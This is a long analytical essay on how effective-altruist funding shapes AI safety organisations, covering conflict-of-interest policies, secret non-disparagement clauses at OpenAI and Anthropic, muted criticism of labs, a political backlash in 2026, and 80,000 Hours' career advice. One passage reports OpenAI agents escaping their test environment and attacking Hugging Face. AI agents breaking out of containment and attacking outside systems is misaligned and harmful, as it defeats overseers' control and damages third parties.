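Several things could prevent capture. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, and foundations with no ties to effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund work on AI safety and governance. Some of Anthropic's money also goes to work that could constrain the company. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and its employees donated $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including prominent supporters of AI regulation. But supporting regulation is very different from supporting a halt, so these gifts are little evidence of how groups that want a halt will fare.

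Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, believes that such groups already suffer, and has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic make the suspicion understandable, but there are other plausible reasons for a refusal. Good Ventures can hardly fund lobbying, Coefficient says it is badly placed to support politically charged advocacy, and its staff may think that campaigning for a pause won't work. Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Elmore's claim about motive goes beyond the public evidence. A weaker claim, that the field's main funder is unlikely to pay for work that directly opposes AI companies, fits what Coefficient has said about itself.

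Her charge against Coefficient reached many readers through Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. A publication can evidently still print an accusation against its main funder.

### The rules that recipients have adopted

Anthropic's scaling policy requires the outside bodies that review the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in it. Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, has pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. Such a non-profit might therefore have reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise even if it owns no shares.

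Transformer asked or checked how several organisations handle this, and found that their policies differed widely in March 2026:

| Organisation | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes none from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from employees of frontier companies |
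| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes *Transformer* | Takes no money from frontier companies and currently none from their employees |

METR's written rule would let it accept a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer. METR said it has generally been much stricter in practice, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. The other organisations have not published a policy, so outsiders can't tell whether they would accept such money.

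Even a strict rule may not satisfy the public. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, an independent researcher, Kevin Bass, argued on X that METR couldn't be independent because Moskovitz was among its funders and held a great deal of Anthropic stock. Afra called this a conspiracy theory in the TMTPost interview and said effective altruists have no hidden agenda, since they openly want to keep AI under control. Bass's claim about the stock conflicts with Moskovitz's and his wife's statement that they gave it up in 2025. But they haven't disclosed which non-profit received it, so outsiders can't check who benefits when Anthropic's shares rise.

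A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed rules for money from any donor who still works at a frontier AI company or has much of their wealth in AI shares. Organisations would publish how much of their money comes from such donors, and many would cap the proportion. The most sensitive organisations would refuse large gifts from them. Other donors could give those organisations longer grants, with independent protection against a funder who declined to renew out of displeasure.

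Disclosure would be the easiest to adopt, but a cap would do more for an organisation's freedom to speak, because the organisation could survive losing a funder. Neither would prevent every kind of influence, and a campaign could lose a grant without anyone breaking a conflict-of-interest rule. The same commenter worried that an adviser with clients at AI companies might stop recommending pause campaigns even to other clients. The clients at AI companies could feel that they were paying for a campaign indirectly, because their money may have to fill the gap left elsewhere when another client funds it.

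Organisations still have some time to set a limit on the funding they accept. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to hold some of theirs until November 2027. An organisation that sets its limit before then can do so without knowing whose money it will have to refuse.

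## Whether allied organisations hold back criticism of AI companies, and why

An organisation might hold back criticism of an AI company for reasons other than dependence on a funder. Some critics say groups close to effective altruism have criticised frontier AI companies later, more softly or more privately than the groups' stated beliefs warranted. If a group thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, it ought to object loudly when a company building that AI weakens a safety promise. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration and its allies made almost the opposite accusation, that effective altruists had coordinated a campaign to turn the public against AI.

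### The charge and its possible causes

A student who had recently returned to AI safety wrote on the EA Forum in early 2025 that they couldn't understand why effective altruists were friendly with Anthropic while thinking its technology might kill everyone. More than 700 people had attended a recent EA conference, yet AI protests in San Francisco drew fewer than 50. The student suspected that many members hoped to work at an AI company one day and, with less confidence, that Open Philanthropy's money steered the field towards research.

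Low turnout at protests is weak evidence, because people who dislike protests can criticise companies in other ways. To establish the charge, one would have to show what a group believed, what it knew about a company's conduct, and what it then said and when. Even if a group clearly said too little, there could be several reasons:

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
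| Access and hoped-for influence | Groups that work with a company press it in private, and criticise it publicly once they lose access |
| Friends and partners inside the company | People spare the company where their friends work, even if their own organisation has no dealings with it |
| Hopes of a job there | People who might apply are quieter than equally well-informed people who never would |
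| Legal restraint | Only people who signed an agreement stay quiet, and they speak once the company releases them |
| Fear of political polarisation | People avoid partisan settings but criticise every company freely in technical ones |
| Sincere agreement with the company's strategy | People say the same things anonymously as they say under their own names |

An anonymous survey could separate sincere agreement from other reasons for not criticising AI companies. Nobody seems to have run one, so the evidence comes from contracts, testimony and what people have published.

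### OpenAI's exit agreements

Legal restraints on criticism are the best documented. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

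Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity and carried Altman's signature.

The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 former employees might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly said they had been released. Its list of possible signers included senior people at the American and British AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The post invited anyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so, which would make others' silence more informative. The list probably overstated the problem,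 since several people on it replied that they had never signed.

OpenAI promised to release former staff from agreements that bound only one side. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, questioned whether everyone had received the email releasing them, because anyone still under the agreement couldn't say so. OpenAI released one former employee from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the ban on mentioning that ban, so the employee had to write back for permission to announce the release. OpenAI left mutual agreements in place. A commenter guessed that these mainly covered the people who had left to found Anthropic. If so, they may still be unable to criticise their main competitor freely.

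Secret agreements like these mislead people who treat silence as approval. Suppose half of a company's former employees have serious criticisms, and 80 percent of those critics would speak if they were free to. Without an agreement, a former employee who stays silent has a 17 percent chance of being a critic. If an agreement deters all but 5 percent of the critics, that chance rises to 49 percent, but an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still estimate 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but the error would affect anyone who deferred to former OpenAI staff before May 2024.

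Effective altruists did respond when the agreements became public. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* appeared on the EA Forum, and a commenter argued that the agreements were probably unenforceable because an employer can't normally impose new terms on people without promising something in return.

### Anthropic's concealed clauses

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then wrote that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He was confident, from private information, that it had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He didn't know of any threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

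In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed that he had signed a secret clause restricting what he could say when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered leaving without signing. When he asked, Anthropic released him from the clause and let him disclose it.

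Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, he added, and Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic had therefore begun changing its contracts about two weeks after the Vox report, but McCandlish explained this on LessWrong only after Habryka's accusation.

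McCandlish also said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka answered that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it, and a former employee said the same of their own. In Anthropic's defence, another commenter, who had been given severance templates for a start-up, considered both clauses standard. That could explain how the clauses got into the contracts, but not why Anthropic kept one after an employee objected, which a later critic, relying on former employees, says happened at least once.

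### What people say about their own silence

Contracts can't be the whole explanation, because most people who work in AI safety never signed one. The most useful testimony is a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* by a signer who is evidently Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. She wrote that many researchers and company employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly beyond a small circle of people they trusted. She listed three main pressures:

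- Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person observes inside a company, so the ban on disparagement matters only for criticism based on public information.
- Companies have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate, apply confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.
- Researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

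As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, but signing had probably influenced her because she wanted companies to trust her to keep her word. She also assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Her account is much stronger evidence that organisations hold back criticism to keep their access to companies than that legal agreements restrain them. It doesn't show what METR would otherwise have published.

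Another commenter thought the agreements mattered less for people in policy or evaluation jobs, who already have good reason to avoid attacking particular companies if they want to look impartial. Someone replied that these people sometimes do need to speak out, and that a hidden personal reason to stay silent is most dangerous then. The commenter agreed.

There is less evidence about friendships and future jobs. Grace observed in 2022 that some people saw campaigning to slow AI as a betrayal of friends at the companies. A LessWrong user discussing why Anthropic wouldn't shut down its most advanced work guessed that the hardest part would be telling close colleagues to give up a project they had worked on for years. Nobody has published a comparison of how willing people are to criticise AI companies when they hope to join one and when they don't, although the job listings that the movement's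 career advisers publish make it natural to worry that such hopes discourage criticism.

Current employees of AI companies have more obvious reasons for caution. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, published in October 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed interviews about extinction risk that the research group Palisade had recorded with AI company staff. He said such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing it, mostly through cultural pressure, and especially at Anthropic. He gave no figures. Some Anthropic staff have spoken publicly anyway, including Evan Hubinger, who in September put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10 percent.

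Sincere agreement probably explains much of the friendliness that puzzled the student. One person who replied to the student's post had become more optimistic about alignment as he did more technical work, and thought safety research was useless without real models to study. Another hoped advanced AI would bring medical progress in time to save members of his family, so he welcomed a company that pursued both speed and safety. Neither was withholding criticism. A third, who had no inside knowledge, thought many members considered Anthropic less likely than other companies to kill everyone. He also suspected a sunk-cost effect, since the movement had put so much money and so many people into these companies that it would now be hard to turn against them.

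These answers can't excuse someone who expects disaster and still says little. But they mean that outsiders can't infer self-censorship from mild criticism alone.

### The criticism that people did publish

The communities have produced much public criticism of AI companies, so the charge of silence is easy to overstate. AI Lab Watch scored frontier companies on their safety practices, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well they manage risk. The long attacks on Anthropic by Ellen and Samin appeared on the communities' own forums, where many members read them and company employees replied.

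Scorecards make criticism specific and let readers compare companies. But even if every company falls far short, a scorecard still ranks one first, and readers may take that as a recommendation. A ranking is also of little use to someone who believes every company should stop.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their restricted environment during tests, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, which both have close ties to effective altruism, published a detailed 91-page independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Outside investigators could hardly have studied the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation. Needing that access could also make an evaluator hesitate before publishing a harsher report.

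The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, is the best evidence that fear of losing their jobs doesn't silence all employees. According to The Stanford Review, a student publication, 1,300 people from the American frontier companies signed it and asked the government to slow the frontier of automated AI development. Signing was less risky than criticising a company alone, since a company can't easily punish hundreds of employees at once. The signatories also asked for rules on the whole industry, so they could sign without accusing their own employer.

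In these examples, the harshest criticism of particular companies came mostly from individuals, while the larger organisations published investigations and ratings. This is consistent with organisations holding back criticism to keep their access to companies. It could also happen without self-censorship, because people who think a company should shut down are less likely to want a job evaluating its models.

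### Whether Anthropic gets gentler treatment than OpenAI

On LessWrong, criticism of Anthropic can be as severe as anything said about OpenAI. When a user asked others to rate the companies, one respondent rated Anthropic's effect on the world at −75 per dollar spent, on a scale where an average AI company scores −100. The same person thought Anthropic might still turn out to be the worst, because its reputation for safety could reassure people and prevent good regulation. Another user thought Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI because it was the most effective at getting people who fear extinction to silence themselves.

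How organisations treat OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to compare because the two companies have behaved differently. California's SB 1047 had sponsors close to the AI safety movement, including the youth-led advocacy group Encode. The bill's supporters attacked OpenAI for opposing it. Anthropic had lobbied to weaken the bill, but supporters welcomed its later letter to the governor, which said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Samin's detailed criticism of Anthropic's lobbying came more than a year later, long after the governor had vetoed the bill.

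The delay fits the charge that allies criticise Anthropic late. However, supporters in mid-campaign had reason to welcome a company partly on their side, whatever they felt about it. Anthropic also had a better record than OpenAI on the next California bill, SB 53, which required AI developers to be more transparent and protected whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and that OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". It would have been unfair to criticise both companies equally harshly over these bills.

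Secret exit clauses allow a closer comparison. Members criticised both companies within weeks, and both changed course. OpenAI's terms were much worse because they threatened people's earnings, and they drew more attention. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) summarises an August 2024 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections and whether the federal government needed to intervene. The gap in attention seems roughly proportionate to the difference in the terms.

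Company safety policies are a more troubling case. Several organisations employ people who follow these policies closely, yet an unconnected LessWrong commenter was the first to point out one of Anthropic's unannounced changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear whether the organisations missed the change or noticed it and said nothing in public.

Barnes favoured a remedy that would help with both companies. A company would mark its most important statements, such as a pledge to pause at a certain level of capability, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. Outsiders would then learn about internal disagreement without relying on someone willing to damage a friendship or a career.

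### The accusation of a coordinated campaign

The opposite accusation was first directed at Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would hurt smaller competitors, known as regulatory capture. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

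The dispute grew in September 2026. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development. The Defense Department answered with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner (2026), *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military (Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The administration already had a separate quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its models.

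A memo then circulated in the White House claiming that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline". It was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people behind the network and called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting them directly to Dario Amodei. Much of the memo concerns whether voters would find effective altruists strange, which has no bearing on whether they ran a secret campaign.

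Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, argued that adherents of the movement were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that he compared their warnings with Bankman-Fried's promises to give his fortune away. Bankman-Fried's fraud is a good reason to be wary of people who claim noble motives, but it is very weak evidence about the motives of Coxon, who gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies.

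The Stanford Review made the most detailed case for coordination. It alleged a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its evidence is mostly about people's connections:

- Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the employees' letter organisational support. One of Guidelight's leaders had spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy.
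- Founders and staff of METR and Redwood had Forum accounts, former jobs at EA organisations, or personal relationships with other effective altruists.
- *The Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the first to repost it, within 15 minutes.
- Two members of Congress who introduced AI bills in July had accepted donations from Anthropic.

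The timing of the newspaper story suggests that Coxon had talked to a reporter in advance, as people with important news often do. Allies may have known too. So his announcement probably involved some planning, and the two non-profits openly helped to organise the letter. But nobody could have planned the rest of the sequence around an attack by OpenAI's own agents without knowing it was coming.

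The personal connections are much weaker evidence of a shared plan than their number suggests. Effective altruists built a large part of the field and still fund much of it, so nearly any AI safety group will have some tie to the movement. If nine in ten such groups would have a tie even without joining a secret plan, finding ties at all four organisations would multiply the odds of a shared plan by at most (1/0.9)⁴, or about 1.5. The Review cites no messages that set out a common schedule and no grant that depended on joining in, either of which would be far stronger evidence.

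amuse, in *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article that defends Sacks, adds evidence about money. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn had recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Its argument is that these groups and Anthropic had the same early backer, so the public shouldn't treat the groups as independent. That is a reasonable concern about disclosure. But an early investor in Anthropic was funding people who spread a damaging attack on Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that its investors buy silence.

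Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* rejects the idea that a hidden campaign could have produced the response to Coxon's post, which received over 100 million views in a day. It argues that if money could buy such attention, the AI industry would have a better image. That answers the claim that the public's interest was fake, though a network could still have promoted the post at the start. The article also describes better-documented coordination on the industry's side. A marketing agency working for Build American AI, the sister organisation of an industry-funded political group, was offering influencers $5,000 per video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Reporters learned of this because the agency made one of the offers to a journalist.

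Effective altruists have denied that anyone is in charge. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health still receives much more of the movement's money than AI does, and that people sometimes misread its ideas because they are a little strange. The head of Giving What We Can thought the lack of a spokesperson was healthy, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told" (Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). The lack of a leader makes central direction less likely, but several organisations could still agree on a campaign among themselves.

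### How both accusations can be partly true

The first accusation is mainly about how organisations treated particular companies before mid-2026, while the second is about a burst of warnings about AI in general after the Hugging Face attack. A group can campaign loudly for the government to slow the whole industry and still avoid saying that Anthropic should stop. By September, such a campaign was unlikely to offend Anthropic, because Amodei was also calling for a slower pace.

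A preference cascade could explain the change from holding back criticism to voicing it without a secret plan. In a cascade, people who have hidden an opinion see others express it, realise they aren't alone, and speak up too. Suppose ten employees share a worry, but only one is willing to speak first, the next will speak only after one person has, the third only after two have, and so on. If the first stays quiet, all ten do, and if the first speaks, everyone eventually follows. An outsider who sees ten people speak within a few weeks may suspect an organiser. Resignations at Google DeepMind followed Coxon's in September, which fits this pattern, although a planned series would look much the same from outside.

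The friendships that may have kept people quiet would also have helped the news spread quickly once somebody spoke up. The non-profits behind the letter added to the effect through ordinary campaigning, so there may have been both a preference cascade and some coordination.

Mowshowitz cites the earlier silence as evidence against the theory that warnings about AI are marketing. He argues that if companies wanted to spread fear to win favourable regulation, they wouldn't discourage their own staff from describing the danger. The argument is plausible, but a company might want people to fear AI in general and still object when employees call its own products unsafe.

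The movement's record also gives both sets of critics some support. *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an *Economist* leader republished by Hindustan Times, notes that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, probably sped up AI by adding to the competition, and now want to slow it down. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Sacks told CBS it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought the technology would end humanity, and that he should explain how he would make it safe or "step aside". Ellen and other critics inside the community have made much the same objection, although they want the companies to stop and Sacks wants development to continue.

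People who had warned that public campaigning would make AI safety a partisan cause were right about the administration, which made the movement a political target within days of the warnings, but so far they look wrong about the public. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and concern had grown since the attacks began. In polling that Mowshowitz quotes, large majorities in both parties supported government action, although voters still ranked AI well below their main concerns.

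## 80,000 Hours' advice on working at frontier AI companies

Few newcomers who fear advanced AI and want to help can judge for themselves which AI companies to work for, and many turn to 80,000 Hours for advice. The organisation's *Work with us* reports that over 10 million people have read its work, and that more than 3,000 have told it they significantly changed their career plans as a result. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board for vacancies it considers especially promising. An older advert, *Open position*, described the board's main purpose as helping readers turn the organisation's advice into specific career moves, and reported that users spent more time there than on any other page of its website.

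Readers can give such advice more weight than 80,000 Hours intended. At the end of 2020, a member of the movement described spending over two years unemployed or underemployed after university. She had heard that EA was short of talent, assumed an EA organisation would hire her, stopped trying to do well in her degree, and applied for only about seven jobs in 2018. She later realised that 80,000 Hours had told readers to keep their options open and have backup plans, but she had listened to the version of its advice that circulated in the community. She had also picked up the message that she should defer, without learning to whom. Her husband noted that 80,000 Hours had since added the misunderstanding to its public list of mistakes.

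Advice about AI companies can lose its caveats in the same way. The caveats matter more here because 80,000 Hours thinks some of the jobs could do serious harm.

### How the advice changed

Before it wrote its first review of jobs at leading AI companies, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 replies it received. They disagree about almost everything:

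- One adviser thought such work mainly hastens everyone's death, and that anyone who must do it should do it in secret.
- Another thought a junior employee's new skills probably do more good than their work does harm, but warned against raising money or creating hype for a company.
- A third advised people to avoid work on the main bottlenecks to human-level AI, such as training large models more efficiently, and told students not to worry.
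- A fourth found the line between safety and capabilities too blurred to guide most decisions.

Anonymity presumably made the advisers more candid, but it also kept readers from checking whether an adviser worked for an AI company, had a good track record, or had taken their view from another of the eleven. A reader who wanted to defer to the panel would have had to pick one adviser based only on their arguments.

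In the review, published in June 2023, Benjamin Hilton recommended top AI labs as high-performing organisations where people learn quickly and gain an impressive credential. In February 2024 he wrote that a lab job could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason the job board listed such roles. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* still cited the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as a reason to join.

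That month 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review. Koehler (2024) wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these companies, but that it still thought some people should work for them.

As of September 2026, the recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) was "it's complicated". The organisation now advises that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It supports jobs in safety research, information security and some policy work, but recommends avoiding most others, including sales, fundraising and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It also offers a rule of thumb: "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to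 ...".

80,000 Hours last revised the review substantially in August 2024 and warns that it may date quickly. Some of it is already out of date. The list of leading companies is from that summer, and 80,000 Hours praises Anthropic's scaling policy for prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, but Anthropic has since dropped the policy's original pledge to pause. A person who follows the review today is mostly deferring to a judgement made two years ago, before many events that would now affect it.

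The organisation's newer output is much blunter. In October 2026 it urged staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current project was still their best opportunity to reduce the danger, and to move immediately if it wasn't, according to the summary in its *Archive* (2026). In November, Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* called for employees to object loudly and sometimes resign. Later that month, a host of its podcast told listeners who asked whether to move into AI safety that she would no longer hedge. Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* argued that the next 12 to 18 months could bring a point of no return.

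She may be right about the urgency, but hedging also protected listeners whose circumstances she didn't know. The member who lost two years had followed advice meant for well-credentialed graduates without dependants, but she had dependants and lacked strong credentials.

### The arguments for joining and the replies to them

Safety research needs the best models, and people inside a frontier company can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental equipment than most outsiders. They can also work directly with the staff who will have to carry out a safety plan. Some work, such as protecting a company's models from theft, has to happen inside the company. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most valuable available to people with the right skills.

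This argument is less decisive now that the field has grown. Government institutes and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research now employ people to test and study advanced models. A company can also keep its researchers' findings secret. The Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that someone who makes an important discovery about alignment may be under a strict agreement not to take it elsewhere.

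One of the anonymous advisers accepted that better models make some alignment problems easier but thought this was no reason to build them sooner. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, and people have only five years between building such an AI and disaster. They could do half the work in those five years, but would need ten years beforehand to do the other half. Bringing human-level AI forward would cut into those ten years. The adviser's numbers are hypothetical, and the argument fails if nearly all the useful work has to wait for the new models.

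**Someone else would take the job.** On this view, turning down a harmful job achieves nothing, because the company will hire the next applicant, who probably worries less about safety. One defender of the OpenAI listings argued that removing them would hardly slow the company down, because there are so many talented machine learning researchers.

80,000 Hours thinks the argument is weak. A company usually makes its first offer to the person it expects to do the job best, and high salaries suggest that good staff are scarce. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that:

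- the successful candidate would do 10 percent more work than the runner-up
- if the candidate declined, there is an 80 percent chance that the company would hire the runner-up and a 20 percent chance that the post would stay empty.

With the runner-up's work counted as 1, the candidate adds 1.1 − 0.8, or 0.3, to the company by joining. If a runner-up who loses the job has a 50 percent chance of filling an otherwise empty post at a rival, the industry gains another 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The candidate's decision then adds a total of 0.7 of a worker's output to AI development.

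Anyone who uses replaceability to discount a job's harm must discount its benefits too. On the first set of assumptions, a person who takes a safety job adds only 0.3 of a safety researcher. A careful person in a harmful job must also use their caution to do something that outweighs the extra progress they cause. A senior researcher who decides what to publish could conceivably do this, but it is hard to imagine how someone who maintains the company's laptops could.

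Another adviser whom 80,000 Hours consulted made a related argument from the size of the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would have enlarged that group by a six-thousandth. The adviser conceded that this reasoning doesn't apply to large actors such as funders. It doesn't really apply to 80,000 Hours either, because the organisation gives all its readers the same advice. If 300 of them followed it into such jobs, they would enlarge the group by 5 percent. 80,000 Hours has said it is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical acts.

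**Staff can change a company from inside.** Worried employees can raise objections, report wrongdoing and make colleagues take the danger more seriously. A commenter on the Forum thought even a largely ceremonial safety role could be worthwhile, since capabilities researchers might listen to a worried colleague they had lunch with every day. Another suggested that an engineer's warnings carry more weight than a safety researcher's, because safety researchers are expected to worry.

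The critics' main evidence is that many people have tried this at OpenAI and left. Raemon thought that keeping one's own judgement there while negotiating with its leaders was a rare skill. He thought perhaps one effective altruist in 200 had enough of it to make joining worth discussing, but gave no basis for the figure. One of the anonymous advisers favoured joining to lobby for safety only in a very senior post.

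Wiblin argues, more optimistically, that companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. If so, much of an employee's influence comes from being able to leave, and skilled people who openly refuse to join have some influence too. This fits the current advice better than the old advice, since it gives employees a reason to speak up but gives outsiders much less reason to join. A newcomer could easily miss the difference. In *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page, 80,000 Hours tells frontier company employees that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and a student might read that as a reason to apply quickly.

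**The experience is useful elsewhere.** This argument has the best support. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's head of governance, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. But 80,000 Hours chose these two as examples of success. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people join a company to learn and later move into safety work, or how many stay and stop worrying.

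Several advisers feared the second outcome. One would not have been surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, made friends there, and came to think the danger was overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another had noticed that people at these companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. Pay schemes that reward staying can also make it hard to leave, and government bodies or independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company.

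80,000 Hours advises people who join frontier AI companies to keep friends and savings outside the company and to stay ready to quit. It also warns applicants against deferring to what managers tell them about the company's good effects, even though managers know the company best. It expects most managers to be honest, but says companies select people who believe in their decisions.

Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the career argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought it very reasonable to join a lab for real safety work, but strongly objected to building dangerous AI to gain experience or influence. The current review is closer to his position than the 2023 version was.

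### The dispute over the job board

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who later criticised the community's support for Anthropic, wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its job board. He pointed to posts in IT support, product management and prompt engineering that had little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours described the board's jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Ellen thought more than half of the board's readers might know little about the companies' history. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job. Ellen published the letter nine months later and complained that little else had changed.

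The larger argument came after OpenAI's safety team broke up and journalists revealed the company's exit agreements. On 3 July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that EA organisations should stop giving OpenAI free marketing. He cited its broken promise of computing power for safety research, its secret contracts, Helen Toner's account of Altman misleading the board, and what former staff had told him. He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but he thought they would need to have a plan and know a lot about the company, and that such people rarely find work through a job board. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though he considered that case less clear.

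Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe. He said the board is meant to show people where they can work on important problems or build the skills to do so, sometimes at organisations whose mission he disagrees with, and that a listing is not an endorsement. About a month earlier, he had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He argued that security staff do useful work even at a reckless company, because the world is better off if nobody steals its models.

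Raemon focused mostly on the safety jobs rather than the security ones. He asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI had labeled work "alignment" when it mainly improved its products, and he estimated a 60 percent chance that this was true of one vacancy on the board. Barnes said he judged jobs by their teams. He didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of those teams to be outright lies, and he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year or that weakened its stated goal. These tests are sensible but slow, since someone could spend a year in a job before the board's staff learned that its description was wrong.

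Other readers objected that people might infer something from a listing that Barnes didn't intend. An AI safety community builder wrote that people who trust 80,000 Hours would see the adverts and think OpenAI was a good place to work. She considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it added warnings. In her view, most effective altruists at any time are new, so the community is slow to notice when 80,000 Hours makes a mistake and keeps trusting it.

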